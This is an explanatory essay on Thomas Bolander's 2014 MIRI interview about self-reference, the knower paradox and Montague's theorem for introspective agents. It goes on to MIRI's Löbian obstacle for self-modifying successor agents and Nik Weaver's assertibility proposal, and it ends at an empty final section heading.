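# Thomas Bolander's 2014 MIRI interview on self-reference and agents that reason about their own knowledge

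## The interview and the paradox it starts from

Thomas Bolander is a Danish logician who studies how artificial agents can reason about knowledge, including their own. On 13 April 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation also interested in machines that reason about themselves, published *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. Bolander was then an associate professor at DTU Compute, part of the Technical University of Denmark; his homepage now lists him as a professor. The interview's introduction describes his field as logic and artificial intelligence, with a focus on using logic to model human-like planning, reasoning and problem solving.

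Muehlhauser asked Bolander five questions. He first asked whether paradoxes of self-reference, which come from sentences that refer to themselves, matter in practice to people who design agents, or whether Bolander was using agents as a setting for philosophy. He then asked about examples of related work in modal logic, any use in industry or government, how researchers choose among problems that may be 10 to 30 years from application, and older theories that waited a decade or more for a commercial use.

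In his first answer, Bolander gave two reasons for wanting an introspective agent, meaning a system that represents and reasons about its own knowledge, beliefs or plans. An agent that works among others has to understand its own role, at least to keep out of their way and see how it can help. An agent also has to notice gaps in its knowledge if it is to learn deliberately. Bolander's doctoral thesis, *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003), illustrates the second reason with a robot that keeps track of three blocks, one black, one dotted and one white. Someone adds a striped block and tells the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but it can do so only if it can register that it has no information about the block's location.

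### Two ways to write "the agent knows"

In the tradition Bolander worked in, an agent has a knowledge base, which consists of formal sentences it takes to be true and rules for deriving more. An agent driving a truck might hold that vehicles higher than 2 metres cannot pass through a certain tunnel and that its truck is 3 metres high. It can then derive that the truck will not get through. None of these sentences is about the agent itself. For introspection, the language also needs a way to express "the agent knows that ...", and logicians have two ways of doing this.

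The operator approach puts a symbol K directly in front of a sentence to form a new sentence, as one does with "not". Modal logic takes this approach and usually explains K by possible worlds. The agent knows something if it is true in every possible world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The predicate approach treats "is known" as a property of sentences, just as "is even" is a property of numbers. Each sentence φ then needs a name, written ⟨φ⟩, and K⟨φ⟩ means that the sentence with that name is known.

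The distinction matters when one tries to generalise. A knowledge predicate applies to names, and a variable can take the place of a name, so an agent with such a predicate can talk about everything it knows, or about some of it. "Some of my beliefs are false" becomes ∃x (Bx ∧ ¬True(x)): there is an x that the agent believes and that is not true. "Bill knows everything Sue knows" becomes ∀x (K(Sue, x) → K(Bill, x)), where K(Sue, x) means that Sue knows x. A standard operator has no place for the x, because only a complete sentence can follow it. Listing what Sue knows item by item does not help either, because, as Jerzak (2017) observes in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, Sue can always come to know something new.

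Bolander's thesis gives an example in which an agent would want such a sentence. A software agent called Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, around the internet to find out about cool jazz. When they return, Ole learns that Bill has been everywhere Sue has been. Ole infers that Bill knows at least as much about cool jazz as Sue, so it questions only Bill and sends Sue off on another job. A defender of operators could add a special "knows more than" operator, but Bolander answered that every new notion would then need its own symbol and axioms, while the predicate approach can define it from plain knowledge. He conceded that a higher-order modal logic might do the same, though he had not investigated this. In the MIRI interview he said that quantifying over knowledge with operators requires at least first-order modal logic. So the predicate approach has the advantage he claimed over the operator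 languages people ordinarily use, but perhaps not over every richer one.

### The knower paradox

A language this expressive also allows unwanted sentences. David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a troublesome one in 1960 through the surprise exam, an old puzzle about a teacher who announces a test on a day that the students will not know in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, they read the announcement as having an extra clause, "or this announcement is known to be false", and then cut the number of possible test days to zero. This left "This sentence is known to be false". Later commentators moved the negation, apparently out of sloppiness, and got the cleaner "No one knows this very sentence." A sentence that says of itself that it is not known is a knower sentence.

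Bolander's version involves one person, Mr X, and a sentence S, which reads "Mr X does not know S". If Mr X knows S, then S is true, because nobody can know a falsehood. But if S is true, Mr X does not know it, which is a contradiction. So Mr X does not know S.

That conclusion is S itself, so S is true. Mr X can understand S but can never know it, although his neighbour Mr Y can. This is odd, but it becomes a paradox only when Mr X goes through the same argument. He reasons as well as anyone, so he follows each step and ends with a proof of S. He then knows S, but the argument he has just completed shows that he does not know it.

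### Montague's theorem

A formal language that contains arithmetic can express such a sentence even without a phrase like "this sentence", because numbers can serve as names. In the coding Bolander adopted, each symbol has a number, and the code for a string of symbols is the product of successive primes raised to those numbers. The negation sign is 9 and the opening bracket is 3, so the string "¬(" has the code 2⁹ × 3³ = 13,824. The name ⟨φ⟩ is the numeral for φ's code, so a statement about sentences becomes a statement about numbers.

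On this footing rests the diagonal lemma, which Bolander sets out in his own entry for an online reference work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). Let T be any theory that extends first-order arithmetic. For every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that T proves

ψ ↔ φ⟨ψ⟩.

For any property φ expressible in the language, some sentence ψ is provably equivalent to the claim that ψ has φ. Diagonalising a formula with a gap in it means filling the gap with the formula's own name. A computer can do this, so arithmetic can describe it. Diagonalising the formula "the diagonalisation of x has the property φ" produces ψ, the claim that the diagonalisation of that formula has φ. That diagonalisation is ψ itself. Strictly speaking, ψ does not refer to itself but describes a number that turns out to be its own code, though the difference does not matter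 for proofs. With "x is not known" as φ, the lemma yields a formal knower sentence λ, for which T proves λ ↔ ¬K⟨λ⟩.

A strange sentence does no harm unless the agent can reason about it. Four principles give it enough to reason with:

- A1: K⟨φ⟩ → φ. What the agent knows is true.
- A2: K⟨K⟨φ⟩ → φ⟩. The agent knows that what it knows is true.
- A3: K⟨φ⟩, for every theorem φ of arithmetic. The agent knows arithmetic.
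- A4: K⟨φ → ψ⟩ → (K⟨φ⟩ → K⟨ψ⟩). Knowledge is closed under inference: an agent that knows "if φ then ψ", and knows φ, knows ψ.

A3 requires very little arithmetic (the thesis uses a weak system known as Robinson's Q), but it covers every theorem, including logical truths and theorems containing the symbol K, such as the equivalence λ ↔ ¬K⟨λ⟩. Bolander reads A4 as a principle about implicit knowledge, that is, whatever follows from the knowledge base, whether or not the agent has derived it. A4 would be absurd as a description of what anyone has consciously worked out.

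By Montague's theorem (1963), any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains A1–A4 is inconsistent. Bolander's proof makes the same argument twice, once about what is true (the left half of the table) and once about what the agent knows (the right half).

| About truth | Reason | About knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. λ → ¬K⟨λ⟩ | choice of λ | 6. K⟨λ → ¬K⟨λ⟩⟩ | A3 |
| 2. ¬K⟨λ⟩ → λ | choice of λ | 7. K⟨¬K⟨λ⟩ → λ⟩ | A3 |
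| 3. K⟨λ⟩ → λ | A1 | 8. K⟨K⟨λ⟩ → λ⟩ | A2 |
| 4. ¬K⟨λ⟩ | 1 and 3 | 9. K⟨¬K⟨λ⟩⟩ | 6 and 8, by A3 and A4 |
| 5. λ | 2 and 4 | 10. K⟨λ⟩ | 7 and 9, by A4 |

Line 4 rules out K⟨λ⟩ because, if it held, line 3 would give λ, and line 1 would then give ¬K⟨λ⟩. Lines 6 to 10 are lines 1 to 5 with a K in front, and they represent Mr X retracing the argument about himself. A3 gives the agent the logic for each step, and A4 lets it apply that logic. Line 10 contradicts line 4.

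Leaving out A2, the least familiar of the four, is harder than it looks. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow 2023) formulates Montague's theorem using only A1 and the rule that the agent knows whatever the theory proves. Applying the rule to A1 gives A2, so an agent that can use its own principles as premises has A2 even if no one wrote it in. The contradiction follows in even fewer steps, since lines 1 to 5 already prove λ and the rule then gives K⟨λ⟩.

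The theorem also rules out much more than the better-known theorem it builds on, Alfred Tarski's proof that no consistent theory of this kind can have a predicate that holds of exactly the true sentences. Applied to knowledge, Tarski's theorem excludes an agent that knows all truths and nothing but truths. Bolander remarks in the thesis that researchers in artificial intelligence never expected to build such an agent. But A1–A4 are inconsistent even though they leave the agent ignorant of almost everything.

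In classical logic a single contradiction ruins a knowledge base, because every sentence follows from it. In the truck example, the agent can infer "K⟨λ⟩, or the truck fits through the tunnel" from K⟨λ⟩. It also has ¬K⟨λ⟩, which rules out the first alternative, so it concludes that the truck fits. The same two steps prove that the truck does not fit, and that 0 = 1. Bolander granted that letting the agent retract sentences when it runs into a contradiction might solve this problem. He added that an agent should treat a contradiction caused by a mistaken observation differently from one produced by reasoning that looks sound, so somebody still has to work out which reasoning produces contradictions.

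Bolander uses the example of a robot and a striped block to show that a working robot could run into the kind of paradox λ produces, even if λ itself looks contrived. Suppose the robot knows the sentence "I know no sentence about the striped block." Suppose also that a sentence is about the block if it mentions the block, which is the obvious definition and one that arithmetic can express. Then the sentence the robot knows is itself about the striped block. By A1 the sentence is true, so the robot does not know it, which contradicts the assumption that it does. The designer did not set out to build a self-referential sentence, but wanted the robot to recognise its own ignorance, which is the ability that made introspection seem worth having.

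### Three ways out

In the interview Bolander listed three remedies: move to a non-classical logic, restrict the axioms of knowledge or the sentences they apply to, or write knowledge as a modal operator.

Bolander's example of a non-classical logic was a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Jerzak works out a different kind, in which a sentence can have the value 0, ½ or 1. When an assumption leads to a contradiction in this logic, the assumption may have the value ½ instead of 0, so its negation does not follow. This blocks the proof at line 4 and allows all the principles about knowledge to be kept. But proof by contradiction is no longer generally valid, and even "if φ then φ", with "if" understood in the usual truth-functional way, does not always have the value 1.

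One can keep the logic unchanged and restrict whichever axiom is too strong. Hardly anyone gives up A1; Jerzak describes a literature that goes back and forth between giving up A2 and giving up closure under inference. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) supports weakening A2. In its propositional version of the paradox, the theory can be made consistent by weakening the agent's knowledge that its knowledge is true, while keeping the principle that what it knows is true. Gorbow instead rewrites A1 with a separate truth predicate, as "if the agent knows s, then s is true", and proves the resulting theory consistent. The new axiom doesn't yield every instance of the old one, because the liar paradox prevents "s is true" from being interchangeable with s for every sentence. One can also keep all four principles but apply them only to sentences that cannot lead to a contradiction,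 which is roughly what Bolander did in 2003.

By 2014 Bolander preferred the modal operator. Propositional modal logic has no equivalent of the diagonal lemma, so the agent cannot form λ, but it cannot form "Bill knows everything Sue knows" either. The logic avoids the paradox more because it can express so little than because it treats knowledge as an operator. Grim argued in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993) that switching from predicates to operators is not enough by itself to escape the paradox, and Jerzak notes that adding fixed-point axioms to a modal logic can bring self-reference back.

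## Bolander's 2003 repair, and why he had left it by 2014

In his 2003 thesis Bolander kept classical logic and looked for sentences to which the four principles about knowledge can safely apply. Four lines are enough to show how the robot with the striped block gets into trouble. Let σ be its claim to know nothing about the block:

∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬Kx).

Here About(x, striped) holds if x is the code of a sentence containing the name "striped". Bolander supposes that the robot knows σ:

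1. K⟨σ⟩ (assumption)
2. σ (from 1, by A1)
3. About(⟨σ⟩, striped) → ¬K⟨σ⟩ (from 2, taking σ itself as x)
4. ¬K⟨σ⟩ (from 3, since σ contains the name "striped")

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other. The argument needs a little arithmetic to check that σ contains the name, but not the diagonal lemma or A2–A4. Bolander compares σ to the sentence "I know only two things about Malaysia", which itself looks like a third thing known about Malaysia.

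In *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988), the computer scientist Donald Perlis had imagined a similar case. An agent with exactly two beliefs notices this and comes to believe that it has only two beliefs, which gives it a third. Perlis attributed the problem to time, since the new belief was true until the agent adopted it. Bolander could not use that explanation because his thesis deliberately leaves time out.

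His solution was to redefine "about". The new definition has to exclude σ, so sentences that mention knowledge should not count. Excluding them is not enough for an agent that also has A3, because it knows every logical truth, including "the striped block is on the floor or it is not on the floor". But if "about" covers only simple statements of position, such as On(striped, dotted) and its negation, then σ is not about the block and line 4 no longer follows. The robot's claim then means that it does not know where the block is, which is all it needs to realise before it asks.

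### Giving up A1 does not help

Since A1 produces this contradiction, a designer might settle for an agent that has beliefs, which can be false, and drop A1. Bolander's thesis considers three further principles, with K now read as "believes":

- A5: the agent does not believe both a sentence and its negation.
- A6: if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- A7: if the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not believe it.

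Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that A2–A6 are inconsistent when added to arithmetic. Bolander proved that A3–A7 are too. His list omits A1 and A2, so his result doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true or the agent to think they are.

The proof uses λ again, which is now equivalent to "the agent does not believe λ". Suppose the agent believes λ. It can then infer that it does not believe λ, so it believes that as well. By A6 it also believes that it believes λ, and A5 rules out this pair of beliefs. So the agent does not believe λ. By A7 it believes that it does not believe λ, and since this is equivalent to λ, it believes λ, which is a contradiction. No agent in this setting can therefore be completely aware of its own beliefs, even if its other beliefs are allowed to be false.

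### A graph of what depends on what

Redefining "about" deals with one predicate. Bolander's general method used a graph whose points are the sentences of the agent's language. An arrow leads from one sentence to another if the truth of the first depends directly on the second. There are arrows from ¬φ to φ, from "φ and ψ" to each of its two parts, from "for all x, φ(x)" to each of its instances, and from K⟨φ⟩ to φ. A sentence counts as self-referential if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself.

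The sentence K⟨¬K⟨On(black, dotted)⟩⟩ is harmless by this test. Its path runs through ¬K⟨On(black, dotted)⟩ and K⟨On(black, dotted)⟩ and ends at On(black, dotted). But an arrow leads from σ to the instance in line 3, which contains K⟨σ⟩, and another arrow leads from K⟨σ⟩ back to σ.

Without the arrows from K⟨φ⟩ to φ there could be no loops, because every other arrow leads to a sentence with fewer logical symbols. K⟨φ⟩ contains only a name of φ, so φ itself can have any complexity. Bolander could not delete these arrows, because the principles are supposed to connect knowing φ with φ. He proved that every infinite path, including one that goes round a loop, keeps passing through sentences of the form "for all x, ... Kx ...". So an agent can't produce self-reference without applying K to a variable. But the agent also applies K to a variable to say "Bill knows everything Sue knows", and the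 ability to say such things was the main reason for treating knowledge as a predicate.

The graph is only a rough guide to which sentences are paradoxical. "This sentence is true" has the same loop as "This sentence is not true", but only the second is paradoxical. "Bill knows everything Sue knows" is also on a loop, because one of its instances is about the sentence itself.

Paradoxes can also arise without loops. In 1985 Stephen Yablo described an infinite list of sentences, each of which says that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be untrue, but then the next sentence would be right about those after it, and so true. Hence none is true, which makes the first one true. So it matters that Bolander's results cover infinite paths in general. Exactly which graphs allow a paradox was still an open problem in 2024, according to his entry in the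 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Regular and grounded sentences

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had already found a safe class of sentences in 1988, which they called regular. These are built from formulas that do not contain K by combining them with "and", "not" and "for all", and by applying K to the name of any formula built in this way. They proved that A1–A4 are consistent when applied only to regular sentences, and that the same holds for A2–A6. One reason is that no infinite path in Bolander's graph starts from a regular sentence.

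The restriction is severe, because a regular sentence never applies K to a variable. Des Rivières and Levesque had obtained their class by translating modal logic into predicate logic, and Bolander remarked that an agent limited to regular sentences might as well use the operator approach.

His first step beyond them was the class of grounded sentences, which do not contain Kx for any variable x. Unlike the earlier condition, this one allows a sentence to contain the *name* of a sentence with Kx in it. The second row of the table shows the difference.

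| Sentence | In words | Regular? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K⟨¬K⟨On(striped, white)⟩⟩ | The agent knows that it does not know the striped block to be on the white one | yes | yes |
| K⟨∀x Kx⟩ | The agent knows that everything is known | no | yes |
| ∀x (K(Sue, x) → K(Bill, x)) | Bill knows everything Sue knows | no | no |

Bolander showed that one can consistently apply all his principles to the grounded sentences, but he called this a "(minor)" strengthening. For the robot, K⟨σ⟩ is grounded and σ is not. The robot may therefore have K⟨σ⟩ in its knowledge base, but A1 no longer lets it infer σ from it. This blocks the contradiction at line 2. It also stops the robot from using A1 to draw any useful conclusion from knowing that it is ignorant.

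Bolander wanted a result for sentences like the one in the last row. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus had published one in 1998, using special variables and a predicate P that was meant to pick out the sentences those variables range over. Bolander objected that none of their axioms prevents P from being true of nothing. If P is true of nothing, any claim about every sentence with the property P is trivially true, and consistency follows almost at once from the 1988 theorem. He granted that Morreau and Kraus had not intended this, and that P is not empty in the model they built. The objection shows that a consistency proof may establish little about whether an agent's sentences mean what they should. The second main theorem in Bolander's thesis also strengthens the result of des Rivières and Levesque. In the same chapter, he returns to notions such as common knowledge, which he wanted to define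 from plain knowledge without adding new symbols.

### Why he moved to modal logic

By 2014 Bolander was working in propositional modal logic, which has no variables and therefore no Kx. In the MIRI interview he said that people choose modal logic because it avoids the paradoxes and often takes less computation. The second reason had not persuaded him in 2003. He acknowledged in his thesis that propositional modal logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a sentence follows, while first-order logic is only semi-decidable, so the program may run forever if the sentence does not follow. But he thought that an expressive language probably had to give up decidability. In the interview he called lower complexity "essential for practical applications".

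Bolander's interests had also changed. His thesis had left out actions and communication in order to study introspection in the simplest setting. He later wanted to build agents that plan while reasoning about what others know, so he became interested in how an agent's knowledge changes when someone acts or something happens. Dynamic epistemic logic, a modal logic that describes such changes, suited this work well, and researchers mostly studied it in propositional form. He told Muehlhauser that he still found quantification over beliefs interesting and important.

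He also offered a more principled defence. In modal logic, knowledge comes in levels. First-order knowledge is about plain facts, second-order knowledge is about someone's first-order knowledge, and so on, and no sentence can refer to its own level. Bolander thought people might work in a similar way. He said studies using false-belief tasks show that children begin to master second-order knowledge at about 4 and third-order knowledge at about 7 or 8. Even adults seldom go beyond the third level, or at most the fourth.

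Bolander numbers these tasks one higher than psychologists do. In one task, a child sees someone move Anna's toy while Anna is out of the room, then has to predict where Anna will look for it. Psychologists call this a first-order false-belief task because the child has to keep track of one belief, Anna's. Bolander also counts the child's own knowledge of that belief, which makes two levels. His third level, which children reach at age 7 or 8, corresponds to a second-order task, such as working out what Bill thinks Anna thinks.

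These findings support a limit on depth better than they support levels. Someone who loses track of what Anna thinks Bill thinks Carol thinks can still easily understand "some of my beliefs are false". That sentence has hardly any depth, but it can't be assigned a level because it is about all of the speaker's beliefs, including this one. Modal logic doesn't limit depth either, since it allows any number of operators in a row. Bolander claimed only that modal logic makes such limits easier to imitate.

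### What a depth limit costs

Bolander accepted that an agent with a fixed limit would fail at some problems, such as the muddy children puzzle with more children than the limit allows. In a version with three children, all three have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy," and then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if they are muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time. Nobody knows the first two times, but the third time all three know that they are muddy.

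Ann reasons, "Suppose I am clean. Then Ben sees mud only on Cal. Ben would reason that if he were clean too, Cal would have seen no mud and would have known the answer the first time. Cal didn't know, so Ben would have worked out by the second time that he was muddy. But Ben didn't know either, so I can't be clean." Ben and Cal reason in the same way.

The eight combinations of clean and muddy children are the possible worlds. The father's announcement removes the one in which everyone is clean. The first silence removes the three worlds with exactly one muddy child, who would have known at once, and the second silence removes the three with exactly two. This leaves only the actual world, in which all three children are muddy.

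Ann's argument is about what Ben knows about what Cal knows, so by Bolander's count it takes third-order knowledge. If Ann is limited to second-order knowledge, she can infer from the first silence that more than one child is muddy, but she can already see two who are. The second silence would help her only if she could work out what Ben had learned from Cal's silence. That is one level too deep for her, so she will never find out whether she is muddy, however often her father asks.

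The puzzle also shows why people want to talk about every level of nested knowledge at once. Each child could see mud before the father spoke, but his announcement makes it common knowledge that someone is muddy, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In his thesis Bolander expressed all of this in a single sentence by quantifying over x in Kx, whereas an ordinary modal logic needs a new operator for common knowledge, with its own axioms.

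### Objections to levels

How much an agent loses by giving up quantification depends on its job. The robot with the striped block loses very little, because the block could be in only a few places. The robot can list them and note for each that it does not know whether the block is there. The thesis gives a version of this that works with K as an operator. Ole, who wants to question only the better-informed of two assistants, has no such list. When Muehlhauser asked about modal logics that could handle cases like Ole's, Bolander named two books on first-order modal logic for agents, but knew of only one paper that combined quantification with dynamic epistemic logic, Barteld Kooi's *Dynamic term-modal logic*.

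Bolander also told Muehlhauser he was a bit surprised to be happier with levels for agents than for sets. Set theory has its own paradox of self-reference, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Type theory avoids it by giving each set a type and allowing it to contain only things of lower types. Bolander finds this much less reasonable than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard modern system, in which sets have no types. But the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. As his encyclopedia entry explains, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory also builds its sets in stages, from the empty set upwards, but does not mark the stages in its language. So he may dislike having to write the levels down in set theory, though they are written down in modal logic too, as rows of operators.

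The same entry, last revised in 2024, reports that most people now consider explicit hierarchies "overly drastic and heavy-handed". Such hierarchies complicate the language and remove harmless self-reference along with the paradoxes. In the entry's example, which comes from Saul Kripke, Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, while Jones says that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. If every statement about truth must be on a higher level than the statements it covers, Nixon's remark must be above Jones's and Jones's above Nixon's, which is impossible. A language with levels therefore cannot express what the two men said.

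Yet their remarks are usually unproblematic. They lead to paradox only if everything else Jones says about Watergate is true and exactly half of Nixon's other statements are false. Suppose Nixon has made four other statements, two of them false. If his remark about Jones is true, only two of his five statements are false, so Jones is wrong to say that most are, and Nixon's remark is false. If it is false, three of the five are false, so Jones is right about everything and Nixon's remark is true. Whether the remarks are paradoxical depends on what else Nixon and Jones have said, which a rule about the form of sentences can't take into account.

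Kripke's example is about truth, but according to the entry, modal logic brings the same kind of levels to knowledge. An agent that only tracks who knows where things are may never need to go beyond those levels. An agent that listens to people will eventually need to, because someone will say that most of what a colleague believes is wrong.

The paradox can also return in modal logic itself. Adding the knower sentence as an axiom brings it back, as *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* does. Perlis argued that modal logics are no safer than first-order ones once they can express the substitution of one phrase for another within their own sentences. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, argues that a paradox like the liar arises with operators even without the rule that whatever is provable is necessary.

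Perlis thought that a machine would need substitution for everyday conversation. Someone who hears that Mr. Smith has arrived may reply that the name "John" would have made it clear who was meant. To follow that remark, a machine has to treat the sentence as an object and consider what it would have meant with a different name. Bolander did not claim in 2014 that agents could do without such abilities. He said that whether they will need self-referential sentences for strong introspection is a much harder question than whether modal logic avoids the paradoxes.

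## MIRI's version of the problem: agents that must trust their own reasoning

In 2013 and 2014 MIRI was working on its own problem of self-reference, but Muehlhauser and Bolander never discuss it in their interview. The only link is Muehlhauser's opening question, which mentions Bolander's thesis and Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote the paper in response to MIRI's research and discussed the topic at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Bolander did not comment on Weaver's paper in his answer.

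The problem concerns an agent that acts only on what it can prove. In Weaver's simplest example, a machine M is allowed to perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. M builds an assistant, M′, to search for proofs using the same axioms and rules, and M′ reports that it has proved A. M knows that M′ reasons exactly as it does, but it still cannot act, because it cannot infer A from the fact that A is provable. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

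### Löb's theorem

Let T be the theory M reasons in, and let Prov⟨φ⟩ mean that T proves φ. To rely on its assistant, M needs the sentence Prov⟨A⟩ → A. Martin Löb showed in 1955 when a theory can supply such a sentence. For any theory T that contains arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list:

If T proves Prov⟨φ⟩ → φ, then T proves φ.

So M can prove that a proof of A would be reliable only if it can prove A anyway, in which case it does not need the assistant. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

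1. Suppose T proves Prov⟨φ⟩ → φ.
2. Add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬Prov⟨φ⟩, that is, that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this argument, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent.
5. Since T and ¬φ together lead to a contradiction, T proves φ.

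MIRI was more concerned about agents that build successors than about assistants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff had written a draft about "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves and with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. They refined it at two MIRI workshops, according to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent that rewrites its own code is also building a successor in this sense.

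Suppose an agent M1 is thinking of building M2, and both reason in T. M2 performs an action a only if T proves the sentence φₐ, "if M2 does a, the goal is met". M1 follows the same policy, so before it builds M2 it has to prove that building M2 meets the goal. It would like to argue:

1. M2 will perform some action a.
2. M2 performs a only if T proves φₐ.
3. So φₐ is true.
4. M2 performs a, so the goal is met.

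Line 3 needs Prov⟨φₐ⟩ → φₐ. M1 does not know which action M2 will choose, so it needs this implication for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T proves the implication only where T already proves φₐ, so M1 would have to approve everything M2 might do, including disastrous actions. M1 also cannot use M2's policy to prove that M2 will avoid a disastrous action, because it would have to prove that T does not prove φₐ, and hence that T is consistent. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

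M1 could avoid the argument by working out in advance what M2 will do in every situation, but then M2 would be no smarter than M1, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda. They take this observation from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who named it the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds something smarter than itself has to argue in general terms that its successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. The obstacle blocks the second part of that argument.

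If K⟨φ⟩ in Bolander's principles means "T proves φ", then A3 and A4 hold, because T contains arithmetic and its theorems are closed under inference. A1 holds if T proves only truths, and someone outside T who believes this can add A1 as a further axiom. But A2 would mean that T itself proves every instance of A1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove every sentence. The knower sentence λ becomes Gödel's sentence, "T does not prove this sentence". The first half of the proof of Montague's theorem shows that λ is true and that T does not prove it, while the second half fails at line 8, where it uses A2. Bolander could choose which principle to restrict, but with this reading of K only A2 can be dropped.

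### A chain of weakening theories

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory than the first agent's. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus every sentence of the form "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 adds the same sentences about T1, and T3 adds them about T2. Each theory above T0 proves that the one below it is sound. If the first agent reasons in T3 and builds a successor that reasons in T2, line 3 of its argument goes through.

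| Agent | Reasons in | Strongest theory in the chain it can prove sound | Further generations possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T3 | T2 | 3 |
| Second | T2 | T1 | 2 |
| Third | T1 | T0 | 1 |
| Fourth | T0 | none | 0 |

The fourth agent cannot justify any successor of this kind. It can also prove less than the agents before it, since T1 proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent and T0 does not. Starting from T100 allows a hundred generations, which may be very few for a machine that improves itself by small rewrites. No starting number allows an unlimited line of successors, because counting down from any whole number eventually reaches zero.

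A later discussion, *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, shows how easily the chain recurs. One side argued that M1 can hold, as a belief outside the logic L, that L is sound, and can then trust any agent that acts on proofs in L. The other side replied that L together with this belief is a new system, L′, which does not include the belief that L′ is sound. So an agent can trust users of L, but not an agent that shares its extra belief.

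Bolander's levels of knowledge would have the same limit. People can reuse the same three or four levels in every conversation, but each generation in a line of successors permanently uses up a level, so the number needed grows with the length of the line. Bolander did not propose his levels for reasoning about successors, and a hospital robot that tracks what a nurse believes about a patient does not need them for that.

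Writing knowledge as a modal operator does not remove the obstacle either. The usual modal logics of knowledge contain both A1 and A2 and are consistent, so an agent described in them trusts itself completely. But their operator K has no fixed connection with what a particular program can derive. If K means "this program proves", arithmetic determines how it behaves. Robert Solovay identified the resulting modal logic in 1976. It has Löb's theorem, K(Kφ → φ) → Kφ, as an axiom and lacks A1. An agent deciding whether to run a piece of software needs this second kind of operator, because it must reason about what the software will derive.

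An agent can also trust its own reasoning too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button, and any day will do. Each morning it reasons that it can safely wait, because tomorrow it will either press the button or put it off only after proving that the button will still get pressed. If the agent fully trusts this argument, it waits every day and never presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naively designed agents either fall into this procrastination paradox or cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites of themselves.

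### Weaver's proposal: act on what is assertible

Weaver first considered changing what the agent may act on instead of what it can prove. Under this rule, if A licenses an action, so does "A is provable". M can then act on its assistant's report. But the rule does not cover some cases in which M seems entitled to act. M might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or M might need to know that every number has some property, but be able to prove only that, for each number, there is a proof that it has the property.

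Telling M to ignore the word "provable" altogether would be worse. Arithmetic proves "if arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Without the references to proof, this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver therefore added a predicate, □, for "is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for the sentence. He allowed the step from A to □⟨A⟩, which he called capture, but not the axiom □⟨A⟩ → A, which he called release. He also used intuitionistic logic, in which one may not assume that a sentence is either assertible or not. With these restrictions, the paradoxical sentence L, which is equivalent to ¬□⟨L⟩, does not produce a contradiction. If L held, L would not be assertible, but by capture it would be, so L is false. Capture then gives □⟨¬L⟩. To get a contradiction, one would need to show that L is not assertible,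 and without release one cannot infer this from L being false.

The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but not that they are true, so it does not conflict with Löb's theorem. Weaver then gave the agent a "box rule", under which □⟨A⟩ ("A is assertible") licenses any action that A licenses. From "A, or A is provable" the agent gets "A, or A is assertible", then by capture "A is assertible", and so it may act. He also proved that if the original theory of arithmetic is sound, the extended one never proves a false arithmetical sentence, either on its own or with any number of boxes in front. This gives designers a reason to adopt the box rule, but the rule relies on their trust in the theory, since the agent still has not proved that its theorems are true.

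Successors that act for themselves are harder, because M1 must approve all of M2's future judgements at once. Weaver weakened the condition for acting, so that M1 need only prove that its action makes "the goal is met" assertible κ₁ times over, written as κ₁ boxes in front of the statement. M2 needs κ₂ boxes, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. If M2 acts, it has proved that its action leads to κ₂ boxes. M1 can infer that this result is itself assertible, which adds the one box M1 still needs. M1 may therefore build M2, and M2 may build M3 in the same way.

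With κ₁ = 3 the chain would end after a few steps, as it did with T3. Weaver avoided this by never giving the κs a value. He introduced infinitely many of them, each greater than the next, which is impossible for ordinary whole numbers. The axioms are still consistent, because large enough numbers satisfy any finite set of them, and a proof can use only finitely many. Weaver admitted that this was nonstandard. He thought Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions of endless chains were similarly nonstandard, and that a standard solution was unlikely unless someone changed the problem. As a simpler alternative, he suggested letting the second agent think but not act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

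### Using probabilities instead of proof

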